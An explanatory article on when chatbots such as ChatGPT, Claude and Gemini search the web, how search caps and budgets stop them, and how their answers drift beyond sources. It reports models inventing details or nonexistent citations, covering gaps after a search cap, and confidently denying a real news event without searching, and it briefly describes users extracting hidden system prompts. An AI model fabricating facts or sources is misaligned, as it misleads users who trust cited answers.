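# How many searches a chatbot runs before it answers, and how often its answers go beyond their sources

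## How a chatbot answers with the help of web search

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language. A large language model, which is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text, writes the answers. The best-known chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can also search the web before they answer and show links to the pages they used. In most of these products, the model determines whether to search, what to search for, and when to stop searching and write the answer. The number of searches before an answer therefore ranges from zero to ten or more.

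Answers also differ in how closely they follow their sources. A chatbot may report a page accurately, or it may add a detail that is not on the page and cite the page for it anyway. Chatbots might make things up because they search too little, in which case more searching would fix the problem. Only measurement can show whether this is right, but the way search works already shows which errors another search could correct.

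### What a model holds from training

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. Facts that recur in the training text leave a trace in those numbers, and the model can later reproduce them without looking anything up. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) called this stored knowledge parametric memory. They noted that it is hard to revise or extend, gives little insight into where a statement came from, and sometimes yields statements with no basis.

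The model's knowledge also has an end date, called the training cutoff. OpenAI's model page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a cutoff of April 30, 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists June 2026 for a model released on September 1, so its knowledge was at least two months out of date at release. Knowledge is also less complete for the months just before the cutoff. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned from data up to July 2025, but its "reliable" cutoff, the date through which its knowledge is most extensive, is February 2025. The model has seen some text from the five months in between but may have missed a good deal.

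### How search results reach the model

A search tool is an ordinary program that runs a query and adds the results to the model's context, without changing the model's parameters. The context is the text the model takes as input while it writes, and it also includes the user's question, the earlier conversation and the operator's instructions.

Anthropic's developer guide *Web search tool* gives an example of a search. The model writes that it will look up when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born, then sends the query "claude shannon birth date". The tool returns Wikipedia's article on Shannon. The model then answers that Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan, and attaches a link and a short quotation. Anthropic counts search results as input, and the sample record lists 6,039 input tokens (pieces of words), although the question must have been only one line long.

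A grounded answer is one that a model writes with retrieved pages in its context and that the chatbot presents as based on them. The model still predicts each word from both the pages and its parameters, and nothing in the procedure forces it to draw only on the pages. Lewis and colleagues observed this when their system wrote a clue naming two of Hemingway's novels, each mentioned in its own retrieved passage. The system relied on the matching passage for the beginning of a title, then apparently completed it from its parameters. This is harmless for a famous novel's title but would not be for an obscure official's university degree.

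### One retrieval or a chain of them

In single-pass retrieval, the system retrieves once and then writes the answer from what it got:

1. The user asks a question.
2. The model, or a fixed rule in the product, either starts a search or goes straight to step 5. This is the search decision.
3. The system sends a query, often just the question itself.
4. The tool places the results in the context.
5. The model writes its answer. The designers have taken the stopping decision in advance, since the system stops after one retrieval whatever came back.

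In iterative retrieval, the model reads the results and uses them to choose its next query:

1. The user asks a question.
2. The model either searches or answers from training (the search decision).
3. The model sends one or more queries.
4. The tool adds the results to the context, and the model reads them.
5. The model either continues or stops (the stopping decision). To continue, it writes a new query in light of what it has read and returns to step 3.
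6. The model writes its answer, or tells the user that it could not find one.

Microsoft now sells developers access to both procedures. In one mode, the system sends the user's question directly to the search tool and answers from the top-ranked sources, with no planning. In the other, a reasoning model manages the search as it goes.

Lewis and colleagues (2020) coined the term "retrieval-augmented generation" for a system that fetched passages for a question and used them to write an answer. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave a model a text-only browser with commands to search, follow links, quote passages and finish. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) had a model alternate written reasoning with search actions. *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) used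 each new sentence of reasoning as the next query.

In the 2020 system, the retriever gives each passage *z* a probability *p*(*z* | *x*), where *x* is the question. This expression includes nothing learned from reading the retrieved passages. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the iterative case as a series of choices. At step *t* the model has a history *h*ₜ = (*q*, *o*₁…*o*ₜ, *a*₁…*a*ₜ₋₁), which contains the question, everything the tools have returned and every action so far. The model uses this history to choose whether to search, open a page or stop, so a name returned at one step can shape the query at the next.

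In an invented example, a user asks where the current head of the National Tidal Survey studied. Hanne Brekke replaced Paul Strand, a Delft graduate, as head in March, after the model's training cutoff. The agency's press release names Brekke but leaves out her education. Her degree, from Aberdeen, is listed only on an alumni page that does not mention the Survey.

A single-pass system searches once, using the question, and gets the press release. It cannot find the alumni page, because that requires searching for Brekke by name, and the question does not name her. The system can tell the user that Brekke runs the agency and that it did not find where she studied, which is abstention on the part that matters. It could also guess Oslo, which is plausible for someone with a Norwegian name, and the guess would look to the user just like an answer found in a source. An iterative system gets the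 same press release, then searches for "Hanne Brekke university", finds the alumni page and answers Aberdeen.

The layout of the web, as much as the question, makes this a two-step problem: had the press release included a line about Brekke's education, one search would have been enough. Trivedi and colleagues give a real case, the question "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" Lost Gravity is a roller coaster, and the Wikipedia article about it does not mention where it was made. A system must first infer that a company called Mack Rides built it, and then search for Mack Rides. As Trivedi and colleagues point out, the text that answers the second step may share neither words nor meaning with the original question, so a better search engine would not necessarily help. (They also measured better answers from the loop than from a single retrieval.)

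An iterative system can stop for reasons unrelated to the evidence. The loop built by Trivedi and colleagues ends when the model writes a sentence containing "answer is", or after eight steps if it never does. In WebGPT, browsing ended when the model issued a command to finish, ran out of actions, or reached the maximum total length of quotations. Operators of current products can impose a search cap, a limit on the number of searches for one answer. If a model answers after three searches, it may have found enough information or had no searches left, and a reader usually cannot tell which.

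### What counts as a search

A retrieval round is one step in which the model sends one or more queries and reads the results before deciding what to do next. Sending several queries together, called query fan-out, counts as one round and suits questions whose parts don't depend on each other, such as the populations of five cities. It helps little with the question about the Tidal Survey. The model might send "Tidal Survey head", "Tidal Survey director education", "Tidal Survey leadership biography" and two similar queries, but it sends all five before it sees any results, so none of them can include the name Brekke. Two queries in sequence would work better, because the second could include the name found by the first.

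Published search counts are hard to compare because they do not all use the same unit. In OpenAI's developer documentation, one search action can include several queries. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2026) counts each outbound request as one search, however many pages the provider reads to fill it. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which collected 1,243 failed runs from eight models, counts tool calls, which include both searches and page visits. Its averages range from 7.4 calls per failed run for one model to 65.9 for another. Counting the links in a finished answer is even less reliable because, according to OpenAI, a model often consults more sources than it cites.

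Searching and reading a page are also separate steps. In the scheme of Yu and colleagues, a search returns a ranked list in which each entry has a title, an address and a snippet (a short extract from the page). To see the full page, the model must take another action. OpenAI likewise lists opening a page and finding text within it as separate actions, and Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes a separate tool that retrieves the full text at an address. In ReAct, a search returned only the first five sentences of a Wikipedia article, and the model had to look up a particular word to see more.

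Snippets are quick to read, but they can cut off mid-sentence. For example, the snippet for Brekke's alumni page might read "Brekke spent two years in Bergen before", while the page continues "moving to Aberdeen, where she took her degree". If asked where she took her degree, a model that never opens the page has good reason to answer Bergen, which is wrong. Models vary greatly in how often they open pages. In the failed runs of Liang and colleagues, one model searched four times for every page it opened, while another opened about one page per search. Two systems that run the same number of searches may therefore read very different amounts.

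### Where a wrong claim can get in

A false or unsupported claim can enter at several points between the question and the answer. The cases below continue the invented example.

- No search: the model answers from training that Strand heads the Survey and studied at Delft, which was correct until March. Kale gave four models questions whose answers had changed since their training, and every one of the four answered some of them without searching.
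- A poor query: the model searches for "Tidal Survey head" without the country and gets the director of a foreign agency with a similar name. Kale's category for this covers queries that omit an essential name or condition, and Yu and colleagues add the habit of repeating nearly the same query after it has already failed.
- A poor source: the query is sound, but the top result is an old staff page that still lists Strand.
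- Evidence that stops short: the press release supplies the name and nothing else, and the model fills in a university. Yu and colleagues separate two faults here. In "premature stopping" the model ends the search before it has what the task requires, and in "synthesis hallucination" it covers a gap in the evidence with material from its parameters.
- Misread evidence: the page states that Brekke lectured at Bergen and graduated from Aberdeen, and the model reports a Bergen degree. Liang and colleagues have a category for such confusions of who stands in what relation to what. A model can also overlook a useful passage that is already in its context.
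- A misplaced citation: the model answers Aberdeen, correctly, but links the sentence to the press release.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through open-source deep research systems, in which models search and read at length and then write a long report with citations. In one of these systems, AI-Q, most errors in the final report arose at the agent that coordinates the others. Roughly 31% of those errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes.

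A run can contain several faults, and it takes judgement to decide which one caused the failure. The annotators in the study by Liang and colleagues chose the earliest error that set the run on the wrong course. The most common cause, at 27.2% of failures, was mishandling candidate answers, a problem in long puzzles where the model has to keep track of several possible answers. All of these runs were failures on difficult test questions, so the percentages don't show how often everyday answers go wrong, or why.

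However, the list is relevant to whether more searching prevents fabrication. Another search can supply missing evidence, and it can correct for a bad query or an outdated source if the model detects the problem. It cannot by itself stop the model from misreading a page or attaching a link to the wrong sentence, and it may lead to more misreadings because it gives the model more pages to read.

### Unsupported, false, and citing a page that does not exist

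Researchers who check chatbot answers report several kinds of fault, which readers easily confuse. One is the unsupported claim, a statement that its cited sources do not back, whether or not it is true. "Brekke studied at Aberdeen", with a link to the press release, is true but unsupported, because the press release does not mention her studies.

A source can support a claim that is false. The sentence "Paul Strand heads the National Tidal Survey" exactly matches the old staff page it links to, but it has been wrong since March. Citation accuracy, the share of citations whose source supports the sentence they accompany, would count this citation as a success.

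A model can also cite a source that does not exist, even for a true claim. For example, it might correctly write that Brekke studied at Aberdeen but credit a newspaper profile that no newspaper ever published. However, a dead link alone does not prove that the model invented the address, since Yu and colleagues list pages that their owners have since removed among the ordinary obstacles to a search.

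Fabrication is a narrower category than any of these, covering only specific false statements that the model made up with no basis in any source. The guess that Brekke studied in Oslo is a fabrication. The error about Strand is not, because it appears on a real page, and neither is the correct answer with the wrong link. A count of unsupported claims may therefore be far larger than a count of fabrications.

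Researchers have long distinguished "unsupported" from "false". FEVER, a collection of claims for checking against Wikipedia, has three labels: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or is not enough to decide. Lewis and colleagues, who tested their system on FEVER, also found that it could give correct answers without support. On one set of questions, it answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases in which no retrieved document contained the answer.

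Some schemes put different kinds of error under one label. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a study of whether language models can grade research agents, has one label for claims that the retrieved source does not support and another for statements that are demonstrably false or invented. But another label covers fake citations, wrong citation numbers and real sources that fail to back the claim, so a total under that label would not show how many of the sources did not exist.

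The result of a check also depends on how much of the source the checker reads. In Anthropic's example about Claude Shannon, the citation comes with a quotation of at most 150 characters, which breaks off after Shannon's dates and the start of a list of professions. The quotation confirms his birth date, April 30, 1916, but doesn't mention Petoskey, the birthplace given in the answer. Someone who checks the answer against the quotation alone would have to call the birthplace unsupported, even though the full Wikipedia article may well include it.

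## What the companies' documents say about when models search and stop

A company can influence when its model searches and when it stops by giving the model written instructions or by building limits into the search tool. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google describe their search tools in documentation for developers, the programmers who build their own products on a company's model. Developers use the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The chatbot apps that the public uses run on additional instructions. Most of these are unpublished, although users have extracted many of the ones Anthropic gives Claude.

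### When Claude searches

As of November 2026, Anthropic leaves the search decision to the model and lists four kinds of request that should lead to a search:

- recent events, news or announcements
- current prices, rates, scores or statistics
- organisations, people or products whose details may have changed
- any request in which the user asks Claude to look something up

Claude answers without searching when a question rests on stable knowledge, such as mathematics, basic science or coding concepts. It also doesn't search when a user greets it, asks for creative writing, or asks it to analyze text already in the conversation. Developers can write instructions that make it search more or less readily.

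The hard part for the model is knowing which details may have changed. A question about today's share price is obviously about the present, but a question about where an official studied seems to be about a fixed fact. In the National Tidal Survey example, that question needs a search only because the agency has a new head, which Claude could not have learned from its training.

Anthropic says one to three searches are typical for finding a single fact, and ten or more for research that compares things or covers several entities. It gives these figures as advice on where to set a search cap and presents no data to support them, so they are a rule of thumb and don't reliably show how many searches models actually run.

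### What happens when Claude reaches a search cap

Developers use the `max_uses` parameter to limit the number of searches in one turn of the conversation. One of Anthropic's code samples sets it to 5. With that setting, a sixth search returns the error code `max_uses_exceeded` instead of results. Failed searches count against the limit, although Anthropic does not charge for them. If two of the five searches fail because the developer has sent too many requests in a short time, Claude can run only three more.

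The API still returns 200, the web's standard code for success, and places the error inside the response, so a program that checks only the code will treat the answer as complete. The cap limits Claude's searches but not what it writes next. Claude can tell the user that it ran out of searches, or it can fill the gap from what it learned in training.

A search that runs properly but matches nothing returns an empty list, not an error. This matters for abstention because only the empty list is evidence, though weak, that the information is not online. A model that treated an error as an empty list could report that no source exists when it had run out of searches.

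In newer versions of the tool, Claude can write a short program that runs the searches and filters the results, so only the relevant parts enter its context. This saves tokens, but Claude never reads what the filter removes. If the program exceeds the cap, it stops with an error. Anthropic also sells a hosted service, Managed Agents, in which web search is on by default and `max_uses` is not available.

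### The search instructions in the Claude app

In its own apps, Anthropic gives Claude instructions in a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the published version for each current model is one that Claude uses in some chats with web search turned off. Anthropic does not publish the versions for chats with search turned on.

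Outsiders therefore learn about the search instructions mainly through extraction, in which a user gets the model to repeat its hidden instructions, sometimes just by asking. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, asked Claude for an exact copy of its tool descriptions and got a list that included tools for searching the web and fetching pages. In September he asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool that its published prompt did not mention. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* that the model replied that separate blocks follow the core prompt, depending on which features are on, and one of them contains the guidelines for web search and citations. A model can misquote its own instructions, so extracted text is weaker evidence than published text.

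The earliest detailed set of search instructions dates from May 2025. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) went through a leaked copy of the prompt, whose search instructions alone ran to 6,471 tokens. Claude was to answer stable questions from its own knowledge and search at once on time-sensitive ones. If it was unclear whether to search, Claude was to answer first and then offer to search. The list of questions that never needed a search covered programming, history, casual chat and "what's the latest news", even though that last question is time-sensitive.

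The instructions set the number of tool calls by the difficulty of the task, from none to 20. A simple comparison called for two to four, an analysis of several sources for five to nine, and a report for ten or more. Words such as "deep dive" or "comprehensive" in the request raised the minimum to five. Tool calls include fetching pages and looking through the user's files, so 20 calls might mean far fewer than 20 web searches. For a forecast of the Federal Reserve's next interest rate decision, the instructions suggested about five searches and one page fetch.

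The 2025 text also said that if Claude was not confident about the source for a statement, it should leave the source out and not invent one. This guards against references to pages that do not exist, but Claude could still make the statement without a source.

By April 2026 the instruction for doubtful cases had reversed. Leaked System Prompts' *Claude Opus 4.7 System Prompt* (2026) begins with a rule that Claude must search before answering any factual question about the present day, including who holds a post, what something costs and whether a law still applies. Claude's confidence is "not an excuse to skip search", and Claude should no longer answer first and offer to check. A second copy, *Claude Opus 4.7 — System Prompt Diff* (2026), has the same wording and marks the rule as new because a March copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6's prompt lacks it.

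Under this rule, Claude could not name Paul Strand as head of the Tidal Survey from memory, because the question is about who holds a post. But the rule covers only whether to search, so a model could comply by searching once, finding Hanne Brekke's name in the press release, and guessing her university.

The prompt that Anthropic publishes for the same model has no search-first rule. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), the Indonesian edition of the documentation, gives the prompt in English. In the version of November 9, 2026, Claude answers questions about current officeholders with what it knew at its cutoff, warns that this may be out of date, and points the user to web search. The published prompt does not conflict with the extracted one, because it is for chats in which Claude cannot search. But the only evidence for the search-first rule comes from extracted copies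 of the prompt. The two copies agree, which makes it less likely that the model invented the rule, unless one copy derives from the other.

*What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares extracted prompts for two later models. The prompt for Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) instructed the model to make one tool call for a single fact, three to five for a medium task and five to ten for deeper research, and to use as few as the task needed. For Fable 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic replaced these instructions with one line: "Use as many tool calls as needed to answer well, and no more."

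The question about Brekke is a good test of the older tiers because it asks for a single fact. A model that followed the tiers exactly would make one call and have to answer from the press release. Breunig guesses that Fable 5 may have followed the numbers too literally, or that Anthropic had trained the newer model more heavily for the task. In either case, the model now decides when to stop by judging what counts as answering well, and the instructions no longer contain a number that anyone could check its behaviour against.

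Neither version of these search instructions appears in the prompts Anthropic published in *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Under a new passage on fabrication in the published Fable 5.1 prompt, Claude should say when it is giving a web address, figure, name or fact that it cannot verify, and should say it doesn't know when it has no real basis for one. The Fable 5 prompt had only a general instruction to admit uncertainty.

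Anthropic has published a rule for one subject, doses of over-the-counter medicine for children, that covers both searching and what to do when a search fails. Under the November 9 prompt on Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), Claude should find the product's label on the web and confirm it against an official copy. If Claude cannot search or cannot find the label, it must not give a number from memory. An older published prompt for Opus 4.7 also had a general instruction to search again if the first results were off target. Anthropic had removed that instruction from the published text by November 9.

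### How OpenAI's tools limit a search

OpenAI sells search through two interfaces. In Chat Completions, a specialised search model always searches before it answers. In the Responses API, the model can answer without searching, unless the developer requires a search. One app built on OpenAI's models can therefore run a search for the capital of France while another answers from training. As of November 2026, OpenAI recommends Chat Completions only for products that already depend on it.

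For questions that need several sources, OpenAI recommends a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. It can refine its searches as it reads, open pages and look for text within them, and at high effort settings it may work for several minutes. A separate setting (low, medium or high) controls how much material from the search results the model receives, but OpenAI does not define these levels by a number of tokens or sources. Developers can switch off live access, but then the model can use only saved copies of pages and may miss recent changes.

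OpenAI also sets a standard limit on the total text that the search tool can return, from both searches and opened pages, while the model works on one request. Once the total reaches that limit, the tool returns no more text, and the model has to answer from what it has already read. OpenAI does not state the size of the limit. If it were 60,000 tokens and each page took up 5,000, the model would reach it after twelve pages and could not read another, even if it needed to.

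Anthropic's cap on searches stops a model that sends many queries, however little it reads. OpenAI's budget for returned text can stop a model after two or three searches if they lead to long documents, so a low search count from an OpenAI model may mean that it read long documents, not that it researched the question less.

Developers can set the budget to unlimited, which OpenAI advises only for demanding research or evaluation runs, because it adds cost and delay. A model tested with this setting might therefore do better than the same model in an app that keeps the default. Even with an unlimited budget, the model's context while searching is limited to 128,000 tokens.

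OpenAI also suggests that developers write stopping rules into their instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* calls these rules "retrieval budgets", but the model may not follow them, whereas the software enforces the limit on returned text. The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back* gives the suggested wording for ordinary questions, which tells the model to start with one broad search using a few distinctive keywords, then check whether the top results contain enough citable support for the core of the request. Developers should also specify which claims need evidence, how much is enough, and what the model should do when it finds none. The model should not automatically treat missing evidence as a factual "no".

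The stopping rule covers only the core of the request. Suppose a user asks who heads the Tidal Survey, and the first result names Brekke. The model now has support for the core of the request and can stop searching. If it then adds a sentence about her career, it has no source for that sentence, and the rule didn't require it to look for one.

The same guide advises developers to describe the result they want and let the model choose how to reach it. It says detailed instructions written for older models can make GPT-5.5 mechanical. Anthropic's reason for removing the tiers from Fable 5.1 was similar, if Breunig is right.

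### How Gemini searches Google

A 2025 version of Google's guide to Grounding with Google Search, its tool for developers, describes a setting called dynamic retrieval. The tool searched on every request by default, but with this setting the model decided when to search. The setting worked only with Gemini 1.0 and 1.5, according to Google Cloud's *Ground with Google Search*. Newer Gemini models decide for themselves when to search, according to *Google Gemini Enterprise* by Parallel, a company that supplies an alternative search service for Gemini.

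Gemini can send several queries for one prompt. In Google's example, the model answers a question about the 2024 European football championship by searching for "UEFA Euro 2024 winner" and "Spain vs England Euro 2024 final score". The second query names both finalists. Either the names came from the model's training and it sent both queries together (query fan-out), or it took them from the first query's results (iterative retrieval). The queries alone do not show which happened.

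### What another search costs

Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 searches, so ten searches cost ten cents, plus tokens. APIYI, a reseller of access to AI models, lists Google's price as $14 per 1,000. Google charged by the prompt for Gemini 2.5 and older models, so extra queries cost the developer nothing. It charges by the query for Gemini 3, which gives developers a reason to prefer a model that searches less. OpenAI charges by the search action, however many queries it contains.

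Anthropic also charges for search results as input tokens, and charges for them again each time Claude takes another step. If each search adds 5,000 tokens and Claude runs four searches one after another, it processes 5,000 tokens of results after the first, 10,000 after the second, 15,000 after the third and 20,000 after the fourth, or 50,000 in all. If it sent the same four queries at once, it would process 20,000. Searching in sequence therefore costs more for the same number of queries, but it is the only way to answer the question about Brekke. According to APIYI, Google does not charge for retrieved text as input tokens.

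### Counting searches in the response record

An API returns a record along with each answer, and developers can use it to count searches. The three companies name the relevant fields differently:

| API | Searches | Sources | Links between answer and sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | `web_search_requests` | search result blocks | `citations` |
| OpenAI Responses | `web_search_call` items whose action is `search` | `sources` | `url_citation` annotations |
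| Gemini | `webSearchQueries` | `groundingChunks` | `groundingSupports` |

The usage section of the record shows how many searches Claude ran. Each search counts as one, however many results it returns. Counting the search blocks in the response is less reliable, because developers can have the API leave out the blocks for searches that Claude ran from inside a program.

OpenAI's record has an entry for each action, including opening a page and finding text within it, so a developer who counts every entry will overcount searches. Queries are harder to count because some search actions don't list them, though most do.

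With Gemini, the number of searches is the number of queries listed. APIYI measured one query from a Pro model, two from Flash-Lite and four to seven from Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the choice of model alone can change the count. If Gemini does not search, the block of search data is absent, according to Parallel, but the block may also be missing when Gemini does search. In *billedToolCalls and groundingMetadata missing from generateContent response*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer reports answers from Gemini 3.5 Flash that lacked this block, although Google's log showed billed searches and the answers contained links that only a search could have produced. This is a single report, but a study that treated every missing block as a decision not to search could undercount searches.

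OpenAI's `sources` field is often longer than the list of citations because it contains every address the model consulted, while the citations show only the most relevant. A model may open a page and find nothing useful, or find the same fact on three pages and cite one of them. The field also includes live data feeds for sport, weather and finance.

The full list of sources helps readers check answers. If a model writes that Brekke studied at Aberdeen and cites the press release, only that list can show whether the model also read the alumni page and attached the wrong link. Gemini's record allows a closer check because it links each passage of the answer to numbered sources. In Google's sample about the 2024 championship, one source supports the sentence naming the winner and two support the sentence about Spain's record.

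### From the documents to the apps

All of these documents describe what a company wants or allows its model to do, but a model can fail to follow its instructions. The models in Kale's tests, for instance, did not always search when they needed to. An instruction to use as many calls as needed is even harder to enforce, because it leaves the model to judge its own evidence.

The developer documentation also may not match how the consumer apps behave. The instructions that Claude receives depend on which features the user has turned on, and the app may not use the model that the user picked. According to the published Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic's safeguards redirect some questions meant for Fable to Opus 5, on average in less than 5% of sessions. As of April 2026, according to Willison, Anthropic was the only major AI lab that published the system prompts of its chat products. People who use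 ChatGPT or Google's AI Mode therefore have no official text that explains why it searched once, several times or not at all.

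## What records of real use show about the number of searches

Researchers and marketing firms have measured how often chatbots search. Some used browsing records or donated chat histories, and others sent their own prompts to the live products. Their figures for ChatGPT range from under 1% of answers to almost 90%, mostly because they looked at different kinds of questions.

### How often chatbots search in everyday use

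The fullest record is in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026). It uses chat histories donated by 613 users of four chatbots, who requested them under European law, which entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds on them. The histories cover 171,264 conversations and include search records as well as the text.

| Chatbot | Turns | Turns with a search | Queries per prompt when it searched |
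|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 690,754 | 42,273 (6.1%) | 3.07 |
| Grok | 53,840 | 3,004 (5.6%) | 4.55 |
| DeepSeek | 36,020 | 1,730 (4.8%) | 2.63 |
| Claude | 64,354 | 1,696 (2.6%) | 1.80 |

ChatGPT therefore answered about 94% of messages without searching. It probably searches more often today, because the totals include older conversations and all four chatbots searched more as time went on. The subject also mattered a great deal. Questions about travel, shopping or the weather led to a search far more often than questions about programming or mathematics. (The query count for DeepSeek is less certain than the others, since the same paper says that DeepSeek's files do not show the queries.)

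Similarweb, a web analytics company, found that 7% of ChatGPT's responses in the United States contain citations, according to Graphite's *Do Not Force Search in Prompt Tracking* (2026). That is close to the figure from the donated histories, but a citation is no longer a reliable sign of a search, because since May 2026 ChatGPT has sometimes added links to answers that show no other evidence of a search.

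Other marketing firms report much higher shares. The agency Nectiv ran more than 8,500 prompts from nine industries, and ChatGPT ran a search for 31% of them, according to Hospitality.today's *ChatGPT performs a search in nearly one-third of prompts* (2025). The share was 59% for questions about local businesses and services but 18% for credit cards.

Semrush, which sells marketing software, tracked the browsing of a large US panel from October 2024 to February 2026. MediaPost's *Search Fills Gaps For AI Chat Queries* (2026) reports that 34.5% of queries used search in February 2026, down from 46% in late 2024. The share of sessions with search ranged from 15% to 66.3% over the period and fell every month from November 2025, whereas the donated histories show a rise.

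Semrush may not have been counting searches. An earlier Semrush study also found 46%, and Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT growing as a traffic referrer, reshaping search behavior* describes the other 54% as queries "with search turned off". A session could have search turned on without ChatGPT ever running a search. Semrush owns Search Engine Land, so this account is not independent.

### How the choice of prompts drives the figures

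These firms sell marketing services or the data used for them, and their customers want chatbots to mention their brands. The firms therefore have good reason to study questions about products, which are also the questions that make ChatGPT search.

In August 2026, cloro, a company that sells automated access to ChatGPT's answers, sent ChatGPT 50 commercial and 50 informational prompts from ten countries, with search available but not required. According to cloro's *ChatGPT Grounding Study* (2026), ChatGPT ran a search for 86.5% of its answers to commercial prompts, such as which project management tool would suit a remote team of twenty, and for 0.9% of its answers to informational prompts, such as what a raccoon is. None of the 274 answers on six of the informational subjects, including history, science and geography, involved a search.

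With a gap that wide, the average depends almost entirely on the mix of prompts. If 7% of prompts were commercial and the rest informational, cloro's two rates would give an overall share of about 7%, the same as Similarweb's. If 35% were commercial, the share would be 31%, the same as Nectiv's. Real prompts don't all fit neatly into these two categories, but these figures could all describe the same chatbot.

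The percentages are less certain than cloro's margins of error suggest. cloro calculated the 1.9-point margin for commercial prompts as if the 310 answers were independent, but they came from only 50 prompts. Another 231 attempts failed. The informational prompts had settled answers, and no category covered the news, so the 0.9% does not show how often ChatGPT searches for facts that change, such as who heads the National Tidal Survey.

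An earlier study by cloro shows how this kind of research can mislead. In January 2026 the firm reported that ChatGPT searched the web for 80.5% of prompts, but it has since acknowledged that every prompt was commercial and that its software had asked ChatGPT to search. Large differences between countries in that study, such as 92% for Ukraine and 46% for Serbia, disappeared in the new one.

Forced searches may have inflated other data too. Graphite found six prompts for which ChatGPT never searched in 600 ordinary answers. A popular tracking tool collected 18 answers to the same prompts, and all 18 involved a search.

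### Different decisions about the same question

ChatGPT can search the web for a question one time and answer the same question from its training another time. Graphite asked ChatGPT 100 questions that compared products or companies, 100 times each. ChatGPT searched 58% of the time overall, but only 31% of the time for "What is the best texting service for business?" None of the 100 questions led to a search every time.

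Differences between models are larger still. Amani and colleagues took the opening messages of 1,000 ChatGPT conversations and sent them to four models through their APIs. GPT-5.3-chat ran searches for 140 of the messages, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 584, Grok-4.3 for 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. But Claude had searched least often in the donated histories. Claude's users may have asked for different things, since programming sites were prominent among its search results.

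ChatGPT had run a search for half of the 1,000 messages when users first sent them, and GPT-5.3-chat did so for far fewer. A test through an API is therefore a poor guide to how often the app searches. The difference may be because the app used a different model or different instructions, or because some users turned on search manually.

Amani and colleagues also used leaked system prompts to swap the search instructions of OpenAI's models. The model o4-mini searched when answering 634 messages under its own instructions and 478 under those of GPT-5.3-chat. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 under its own instructions and 169 under those of o4-mini. The instructions affected how often the models searched, but most of the difference came from the models themselves.

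### Answers without a search in search mode

In everyday use, a chatbot may have no reason to search. Chatbots probably search more on a site where people go specifically to try out chatbots with web access. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues built such a site and describe it in *Search Arena* (2025). A visitor asks a question, two anonymous models with search tools answer it, and the visitor can vote for the better answer. Between March 18 and May 8, 2025, the site collected 24,069 conversations from 11,650 users.

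*The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 13,929 answers from the site's March and April logs. The logs showed no web page visits for 15.6% of them. The share was 34% for Google's Gemini models, 24% for OpenAI's GPT-4o models and about 2% for Perplexity's Sonar models.

Many of these answers may not have needed a search. In the full Search Arena data, only 19.3% of prompts asked for a simple fact, and others asked for creative writing or changes to a text. The logs may also be incomplete. Strauss and colleagues found that 7% of the links in GPT-4o's answers were missing from its logs, and they suspect that OpenAI discloses only some of the pages its models read. Gemini's records may have gaps too, since one developer reported being billed for searches that were missing from its responses. The shares are therefore best read as upper limits,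 and they describe models from early 2025.

Strauss and colleagues studied whether chatbots credit publishers for their work, so they did not check whether the answers given without a search were correct.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On January 3, 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT insisted that the United States had not invaded Venezuela. Perplexity also rejected the premise, saying that Maduro was still president as of late 2025 and that claims to the contrary probably came from "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios".

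Wired called such answers "expected behavior", because a model's training data stops at a cutoff date, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT that Wired used. Wired advised readers to remember that chatbots are likely to be "stuck in the past".

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed, in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). It gave ChatGPT the same prompt on January 5, and this time ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the earlier error came from ChatGPT's decision not to search. Companies advertise live search as the way to keep answers current, and the Tow Center argued that failing to use it for a plain question about the news is a product defect. It also argued that Wired's advice leaves users to guess when a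 chatbot has failed to search, because they have no way to tell.

Perplexity's spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" before answering it. He said the model therefore used less computing power on it and may have answered from old data.

The Tow Center has the stronger argument. Old training data explains where the false denial came from, but not why some models got the story right, since every model has a training cutoff. Gary Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, notes that Claude and Google did not make the mistake in Wired's test. In another test, by the Indian outlet Republic World (2026), ChatGPT called the capture fictitious, while Gemini, Grok and even Perplexity did not.

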